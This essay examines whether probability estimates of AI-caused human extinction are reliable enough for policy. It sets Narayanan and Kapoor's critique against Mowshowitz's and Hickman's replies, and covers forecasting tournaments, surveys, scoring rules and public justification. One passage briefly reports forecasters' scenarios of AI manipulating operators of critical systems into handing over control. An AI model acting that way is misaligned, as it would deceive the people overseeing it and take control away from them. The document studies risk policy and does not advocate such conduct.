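# Are AI existential risk probabilities too unreliable for policy? Narayanan and Kapoor versus Zvi Mowshowitz

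## The estimates in circulation before July 2024

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI x-risk) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Researchers, forecasters and officials have estimated its probability, and a person's estimate is informally called their "p(doom)". Published estimates range from a small fraction of one percent to more than fifty percent. In the summer of 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor publicly disagreed with Zvi Mowshowitz about whether governments should use such estimates at all.

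Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. Narayanan earlier showed how to identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and Kapoor has documented errors in scientific studies that rely on machine learning. They set out their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with a long weekly survey of AI news and research.

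Most of the figures in dispute came from a 2022 forecasting tournament and a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

### Making and grading a probability

Suppose a commuter wants to know the chance that someone will steal her bicycle if she leaves it at the station tonight. The station has records of 1,000 bicycles left overnight, and thieves took five. Those 1,000 bicycles are her reference class, the past cases she treats as similar enough to her own. The base rate is how often the event happened within that class, here 0.5%. If she had counted only expensive bicycles, or only winter nights, she might have found a different base rate, and she can't tell from the records which class is right.

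People also state probabilities without any records to base them on. A man who says there is an 80% chance his sister will be late for dinner is giving a subjective probability, which is a number for how strongly he believes something, whatever the belief is based on. Calibration is how closely such numbers match what then happens. If he says 80% before a hundred dinners and she is late for about eighty of them, he is well calibrated.

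Expected value is a way to use probabilities in decisions. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a bicycle is worth $600 and has a 5% chance of being stolen within a year, the expected loss is $30. A lock that stops every thief for that year is worth buying at $20 but not at $40.

Two scoring rules are standard for grading individual forecasts. In both, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

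Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

A lower Brier score is better, and so is a logarithmic score closer to zero. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.7, about −0.36. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.49 and about −1.20. The two rules diverge at the extremes. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while the logarithmic score is minus infinity.

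Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that this guarantee holds when each forecaster's pay depends on their own score, but not when forecasters all compete for a single prize.

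None of this works without an outcome, and a forecast about human extinction by 2100 has none for decades. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to receive a reward for predicting it. For these reasons, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly. Two of the three then ran a tournament designed around the problem.

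### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Many of the earlier estimates came from individuals. Rose Hadshar collected several in a write-up with the tournament's organisers. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential catastrophe from AI, which he defined more broadly than extinction, at 10% over roughly a century. James Fodor put extinction at 0.0005% over the same period. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, broke the question into steps up to 2070. He gave 65% to advanced, goal-directed AI becoming feasible and affordable, then 80% to strong incentives to build it. He gave 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% to some of these systems seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. The product is about 14%, and further steps brought the figure for existential catastrophe down to 5%. Separating the steps shows where people disagree,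 though the probability of each step is still subjective.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, to answer identically worded questions. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions whose outcomes are now known, in this case mostly about elections, prices or protests over a year or two. The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and related risks. They had volunteered for months of forecasting. Ezra Karger, an economist who runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, called them a "convenience sample" in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective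 altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their numbers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote out their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words.

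The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For questions that would resolve soon, the organisers put money in escrow and used a proper scoring rule, with bonuses due in 2024 and 2030. According to the institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, there were also bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

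That second requirement is reciprocal scoring, which the organisers used because nobody could check the outcome. On each long-run question, participants gave three numbers: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. The organisers scored only the two predictions. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4%, someone who had predicted 0.5% would score better than someone who had predicted 5%, whatever happens by 2100. The organisers hoped that when the target group was well informed, the best way to predict its answer would be to think hard about the true one.

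An experiment Karger described to 80,000 Hours provides some evidence for this. It split 1,500 members of the public evenly into three groups. One group just gave forecasts, one earned money for accuracy against real outcomes, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But the questions were short-run and had answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for events with no precedent. The method also matters less for the famous numbers, because the tournament report mainly presents participants' own beliefs, which carried no reward for accuracy.

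Hadshar tabulates the following medians for those beliefs. Extinction here means a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| AI-caused outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
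| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. For extinction by 2100, a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile is too close to zero to read off the published chart. The AI experts' median of 3% comes from just 29 people.

The two groups agreed in part. Their median dates for advanced AI, defined by a long list of capabilities, were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100, about 0.004%. Karger cited this as evidence against the idea that experts simply exaggerate every danger, though natural extinction is also the risk for which a base rate is easiest to find. The groups disagreed about what advanced AI would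 do to the world. The less worried participants were more confident that regulation, technical safety work or plain caution would limit the danger.

Some of the organisers' findings favour the lower numbers. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower risks themselves. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also good at forecasting the distant future, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar also offers a simpler explanation. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another, and they are a small community who have discussed forecasts for years. The institute's later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,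 found the groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

A separate survey of the public is harder to dismiss. When the organisers asked people for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

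Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. This finding is harder to interpret because about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants also complained of hasty notes and slow replies in the online discussions.

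The institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and again neither group changed its estimate much. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, which included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the same groups gave 40% and 30%, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about timing.

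### The AI Impacts survey

The other much-quoted source was a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, the third in a series that began in 2016. The group contacted people who had published in the past year at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher.

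The headline figure comes from a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question is also broader than the tournament's because it has no end date and includes outcomes in which humans survive but are permanently and severely disempowered.

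Critics complained chiefly about non-response bias, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future. If the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 4%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6%, not 16%. Nobody knows what they would have said, and their answers could equally have been higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It reports a mean of 50.5% among people who answered a version of the same question before a discussion at Harvard University. The paper lists self-selection, small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress as likely reasons for the higher mean.

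Wording also affected the forecasts within the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, nearly seventy years apart, though the two events are almost the same. Grace and colleagues warned readers not to treat such predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, and saw them as one piece of evidence among several.

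### The numbers in politics

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, gave her p(doom) as 15% and presented it as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that her answer bewildered experts. It was about forty times the superforecasters' median for extinction, and higher than the estimates of three quarters of the tournament's AI experts. It is hard to say whether the comparison is fair, because a p(doom) given in conversation usually has neither a date nor a definition of doom. The tournament's organisers had spent about six months on definitions to avoid this problem.

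Not every political appeal gave a probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

The centre's lobbying arm went on to co-sponsor California's SB 1047, the bill that dominated American argument about AI in the summer of 2024. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced it in February. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care against "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Supporters thought these were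 modest requirements given what might go wrong. Opponents, including large technology companies, investors and some academics, objected that the bill addressed dangers nobody had shown to be likely and would discourage the open release of models.

The state Senate had passed the bill in May, and it was still before the Assembly when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in July. The bill did not give a probability of extinction, but the two sides were clearly assuming very different ones.

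## July 2024: the case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on 26 July 2024, as the first of a planned series on how governments should approach AI existential risk. They argue that no existing estimate of the risk is reliable enough to help governments decide which dangers deserve attention, and that the numbers mislead people who use them. They also explain why a reliable estimate would be useful. Governments can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and nobody expects them to plan for an alien invasion, but if they wait for firm evidence that AI could wipe out humanity, it may be too late to act. If someone could show that the risk was 10% over a few decades, AI would obviously be a top priority.

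Narayanan and Kapoor call their objection to using x-risk estimates in policy empirical: the estimates we have are very poor, and better evidence could in theory change that, though they don't expect it to. They don't object to researchers forecasting x-risk, or to companies using the forecasts in private decisions. They also don't claim that a unique event cannot have a probability, a doubt that Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) associate with John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. On that question they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends such probabilities. Some critics missed that the objection was empirical. Within about a week, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence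 comes in. But a person can accept that theory and still think somebody else's belief is a bad reason to pass a law.

### What a government owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the forecaster must supply the explanation. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because listeners can ignore them, but citizens can't ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a limit on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would bear the burden,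 to help prevent a speculative danger.

Political philosophers call this kind of requirement public justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* sets out a version in which a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Many defenders add a presumption in favour of liberty, so that people remain free when the justification fails. But they ask what citizens would endorse if they were better informed and reasoned well, and hardly any require actual agreement. Disagreement about AI risk is therefore not enough to make a restriction illegitimate.

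John Rawls, the most influential theorist of public justification, allowed appeals to science only where its conclusions were uncontroversial. Every published p(doom) would fail that test. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, argue that requiring a scientific consensus is too strict. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to make decisions about masks and school closures before scientists agreed on whether they worked. The tobacco industry delayed a consensus on smoking and cancer by paying researchers to cast doubt on the evidence. Ward and Creel would instead accept a claim if it follows from shared standards for judging evidence, even when some experts reject it.

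They also explain how hedging can help a claim qualify. Researchers who test a drug on rodents may disagree about what animal studies can prove, and therefore about whether the drug slows Parkinson's disease in people, but still agree that it slows the disease in rodents by four to six weeks. By the same reasoning, "AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100" would probably fail, because no shared method leads to that number. "Informed forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude, and many of them do not consider the risk negligible" would pass. Such a modest claim could support a cheap precaution more easily than an expensive one.

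### Past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: point to past cases, reason from a theory, or ask for trust in the forecaster's judgement. Most everyday risk estimates rely on past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Its estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it chooses, which it can tolerate. Past cases are harder to find in international politics. No country had left the euro before 2015, so a forecaster asked whether Greece would do so had no direct precedent. Tetlock suggested several reference classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this kind of reasoning can be useful even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

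They think it fails for AI. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the two main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers the most literal reference class, deaths that AI has already caused, and finds too few for a usable trend. Such a trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from current AI, and people are worried about future systems. A low estimate based on the historical record would be as poorly founded as a high one.

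Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI extinction has no reference class because it is unlike any other event, but they then add that this is a difference of degree, which is in tension with the first claim. A difference of degree would lead us to expect a very wide range of estimates, which would still be of some use. Suppose an analyst tries a dozen reference classes and gets answers from one in a million to 10%. A precaution that is justified at one in a million is then justified anywhere in the range, and a policy that makes sense only above 20% can be ruled out. Most of the policies people actually argue about fall between those limits, so the range can't show whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is about relevance. If all twelve classes leave out the question of control, there is no reason to trust even the ends of the range.

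Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that other grave risks have the same defect. She cites James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear war from one wartime use and a few close calls to forecasting a modern US election from results before 1804. Acton still thinks forecasting nuclear war is worthwhile because it makes forecasters ask how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. That is a good reason to make forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to making them. Hickman would still have to show that the resulting number can justify a law to someone who rejects it.

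### Theory

A forecaster with a good enough theory doesn't need precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes can be that precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them.

Asteroid impacts are a real case in which the risk estimate depends heavily on theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to larger ones that nobody has seen. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an impact above a certain energy happens once a year, and impacts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. An impact 100 million times as powerful would then happen about once in 100 million years, a chance of one in a million per century. To find how large an impact would cause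 a global catastrophe, researchers use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as the brain, but they also have to make assumptions about how much computation the brain does. Even if all these assumptions were right, the estimates would only help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

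Other models do address control. Carlsmith's chain of steps is one, and Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, offers another, with a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The inputs to both are guesses. Bates's main point is that averages mislead when the probabilities in such a chain are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose a chain has two independent steps, each with a probability of either 1% or 90%, and you think the two values equally likely. The risk is then 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% or 0.01%, with equal chances. The average is about 21%, but the median is 0.9%, and there is a three-in-four chance that the risk is below 1%. Two analysts could agree about every input and still publish figures more than twenty times apart, if one reported the average and the other the median.

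### Judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only report how likely something seems to them. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that judgement still has to draw on precedents or theory, and that a subjective estimate only lets the forecaster avoid showing how. Their main evidence is how widely estimates varied in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Even after months of argument, the AI experts' upper-quartile estimate was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

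The participants' written rationales impressed Narayanan and Kapoor even less. Some participants imagined that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind such speculation, but saw no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's. Some people within the field have similar doubts. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel found that most of the classic arguments tend to depend on fuzzy concepts and toy thought experiments, and was unsure that they count as strong evidence.

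A careful forecaster also has to allow for being wrong about the whole problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this allowance often matters more than the original estimate when a risk is improbable but severe. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but you think there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is actually 5%. Your overall estimate is then about 0.05%, five hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from your guesses of 1% and 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor find Bostrom's advice reasonable but point out that following it requires guessing, because no model can provide the probability that it is itself wrong.

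Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events this rare, so a good track record isn't a reason to trust these forecasts. They don't think averaging many forecasts solves the problem either. Averaging tends to cancel out independent errors, but a bias that most forecasters share will remain in the average. They also warn against reading too much into agreement in future tournaments, since participants can now start from the published medians and adjust them slightly.

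Policymakers also need to know how much confidence to place in a probability, because two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor take this point from the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who divide confidence into three dimensions. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts do badly on two of them, because the evidence behind the forecasts is weak and the range of reasonable opinion is wide.

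### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will reasonably think it could do great harm. The AI safety community is more insular, and there, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. This could bias the group's estimates even if its members judge the evidence fairly.

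Election forecasters who consistently favoured incumbents would be found out after a few elections. Extinction forecasts have no such check, and people get little new evidence that could move them away from their initial views.

The suspicion of bias is more convincing for the experts in the tournament than for the superforecasters, because ties to effective altruism were much more common among the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, partly because past research found that specialists forecast worse than trained forecasters. They don't estimate the size of the bias. If the true risk were 0.01%, the AI experts' median of 3% would be 300 times too high, which is a lot to attribute to selection and social pressure. Bias could also lower the estimates, since people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it, and people who profit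 from it have reason to play down the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and leave them aside.

### Pascal's wager

It often doesn't matter whether a minister believes the risk is 1% or 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a process in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. A plain sentence would do as well as a number, and they praise the Center for AI Safety's statement for being "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it.

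The numbers matter more when someone uses them to calculate expected value. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think that anyone who accepts this calculation will conclude that governments should increase spending on AI risk by orders of magnitude and consider stopping AI development. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that preventing extinction comes before everything else, however small the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational even if God is extremely unlikely to exist, because the possible reward is infinite.

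The problem remains with lower estimates. Even a 0.01% risk means an expected loss of 800,000 lives, enough to justify a very large programme. The objection is therefore partly to expected-value reasoning itself, whoever makes the forecasts. The calculation also leaves out the policy's effect on the risk. A pause in AI development would prevent eight million expected deaths if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, but cause eight million if it raised the risk to 1.1%, and nobody can tell from the original 1% estimate which would happen.

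Governments would still have to judge probabilities if they gave up such calculations. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers make this point in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as a guide to extreme events. They concede that their methods will probably improve forecasts less and less as events become rarer. But no government can guard against every possible disaster, and when it sets priorities it implicitly judges how probable each one is. If officials refused to make such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology. Tetlock and his colleagues mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor can make the same kind of judgement about the pair's own example of an alien invasion, dismissing it because it seems wildly improbable,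 even though they have no reference class or theory for it.

### What they recommended

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject policies that seem compelling only if x-risk is urgent and serious, especially restrictions on AI development. They consider such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase x-risk, and they promised to argue for this in a later essay. They think governments should instead choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should become better at responding to new evidence. They accept that forecasters can keep publishing, but want them to explain their methods and evidence, as the tournament's organisers did. They also think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report the totals.

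Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for forecasts of concrete AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on these, but meaningful milestones are difficult to choose. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it was not very informative. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which a model could pass without being able to do anyone's job. They would prefer forecasts of how AI changes people's work, of disruption in the labour market, or of military spending on AI, although such outcomes are harder to define.

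Hickman thought the recommendations themselves relied on estimates. She asked how much restrictions would increase x-risk, if they would, and which range of estimates good policies had to fit. A policy that is worthwhile even at zero risk avoids this problem. But the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, even if it doesn't say by how much.

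It is also unclear how much the argument depends on the numbers being unreliable. Suppose scientists could calculate AI risk as they do asteroid risk, the answer was 3% by 2100, and anyone could check the working. Reasonable people could no longer reject the estimate, but they could still disagree about how much freedom to give up to reduce a 3% risk. If such disagreement ruled out a law, very few laws would survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as the most powerful objection to public justification. A common answer is that people will accept an imperfect rule over no rule at all, but by that more lenient standard some restrictions on AI could be justified too.

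Restrictions on AI development might be justified without an estimate of the probability of extinction. Governments control trade in nuclear materials without agreeing on the chance of nuclear war, and SB 1047 contained no figure for extinction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the estimates, they have defeated the case for laws that depend on them. To reject restrictions in general, they also needed to show that the restrictions would do more harm than good, and in July 2024 they had not yet made that argument.

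## August 2024: Mowshowitz's objections and the dispute over forecasting skill

Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 1 August 2024, six days after the essay appeared, in *AI #75: Math is Easier*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. The reply is a few short paragraphs in a post that takes more than two hours to read aloud and mostly covers other news. Mowshowitz gives most of his objections only a sentence or two, but other critics made similar ones in more detail.

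### Numbers for imprecise beliefs

Mowshowitz agrees that p(doom) estimates are imprecise. He writes that people should take them "exactly the right amount of seriously", as a way to discuss questions that have no precise answer. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes the estimates as feelings dressed up as numbers. Mowshowitz rejects this description because many people have thought hard about the question. He adds that even if an estimate were mostly a feeling, a number would still be the best way to express it.

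Molly Hickman supports this in her own reply to the essay. She cites a study in which Richard Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to various common phrases, and their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor use such a term themselves when they discuss what to do if the risk is "negligible".

People can also use numbers to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because they imply a one in 100,000 chance (1% of 0.1%) of the attack followed by extinction, which is ten times the person's estimate for extinction by any route. The mistake is Hickman's,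 but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "a bit less unlikely".

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to people using numbers this way among themselves, but they worry about readers who trust a risk estimate more because it has a number in it and don't ask where the number came from. A legislator who sees "10%" in a briefing may not know, as Mowshowitz does, that a p(doom) is a rough summary of someone's outlook. Mowshowitz doesn't discuss such readers.

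Mowshowitz himself doesn't need much precision. He sorts people into about five groups by their p(doom), one of which covers everything from 10% to 90%. He calls this range the Leike Zone, after the AI safety researcher Jan Leike, who had given it as his own estimate, and says the wise response is mostly the same throughout. But the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, are both below the zone, so it doesn't help a government decide whether the difference between them matters.

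A single estimate can also leave out what a government most needs to know, which is how much regulation would reduce the risk. Suppose one woman puts the risk of extinction at 20% without new regulation and 2% with it, and thinks the two futures equally likely. Her p(doom) is 11%. Her neighbour's is also 11%, but he thinks the risk is the same whatever governments do, so only she has a reason to support regulation. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter suggested that people who have thought hard about the question should give pairs of estimates like hers.

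Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI is likely to kill everyone, doesn't find it useful to trade p(doom) figures. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he would instead ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, and would accept "nothing" as an answer. This is harder to answer than a question about p(doom), for which most people already have a rough figure in mind, but the answer is more informative for a government.

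Mowshowitz also reads much of the essay as arguing that nobody can give a probability for an event unless many similar events have already happened. That claim is broader than the one Narayanan and Kapoor made. They accept estimates of asteroid risk, for example, and see some use in forecasting events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is still hard to apply consistently. One reader of the essay asked what governments should do if a large share of national security specialists put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in 2025 at around 5%. The specialists would have few precedents and no reliable theory, but ignoring them would be reckless. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that these specialists know things other people don't, for example about Russian military doctrine and the movement of warheads. They deny that AI forecasters have comparable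 knowledge. If some people do understand AI well enough to judge where it is heading, the lack of precedents is a weaker reason to ignore them.

### What a track record can show

Mowshowitz calls it absurd to say that forecasting skill can't be measured, since forecasters have track records. But he leaves out that Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim only about forecasting "unique or rare events". They call track records invaluable in geopolitics.

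Hickman's main example is a Metaculus question, posted in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Hickman wants people who make claims about AI to be just as accountable. She thinks that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should trust them less when they call it hype. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they favour forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason.

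Mowshowitz makes a stronger objection when he points out that the essay cites superforecasters while denying that anyone can measure the relevant skill. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts because trained forecasters have done better on other subjects. If that skill doesn't carry over to forecasting AI extinction, that record is a poor reason to prefer them.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make a mathematical argument about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below a floor, e, of 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event, so F is the better forecaster. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F to have a 95%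 chance of the better average score.

The two differ only on events with a true probability below e, which are 1% of the total. On such an event, with true probability p, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (e − p)². Adding this up over every p from 0 to e, and doing the same for the logarithmic score, gives G's average loss per event:

Brier score: e³/3, or about 0.00000033

Logarithmic score: about e²/4, or 0.000025

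Luck changes individual scores by far more than this loss. The standard deviation of a single score is about 0.2 under the Brier rule and 0.5 under the logarithmic rule. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the noise only by the square root of N, so the number of forecasts needed is proportional to one over the square of the loss. This gives the essay's figures of 1/e⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constant factors, which raise the numbers to about two billion and two trillion, so on their own assumptions the problem is even harder than they say.

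But the result depends heavily on F and G forecasting different events. F could easily lose by getting less predictable questions or having bad luck on events with a true probability near 50%. Most tournaments, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, give everyone the same questions. F and G would then have identical scores on 99% of them, so luck on those questions would not affect which of them won.

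Under the logarithmic rule, F's average advantage per event is still e²/4, but the variance of the difference between their scores is now also only about e²/4. The number of forecasts F needs for a 95% chance of finishing ahead is:

N ≈ 1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)² ≈ 11/e² ≈ 110,000

The Brier score requires about 80,000 questions. That is still far more than any tournament includes, but thousands of times fewer than would be needed with separate events.

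An easier way to catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks is to look only at their low-probability forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 299 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% had been right every time, the chance of this would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under the usual 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The same test requires 99 forecasts at 3%, 787 at 0.38% and about 30,000 at 0.01%.

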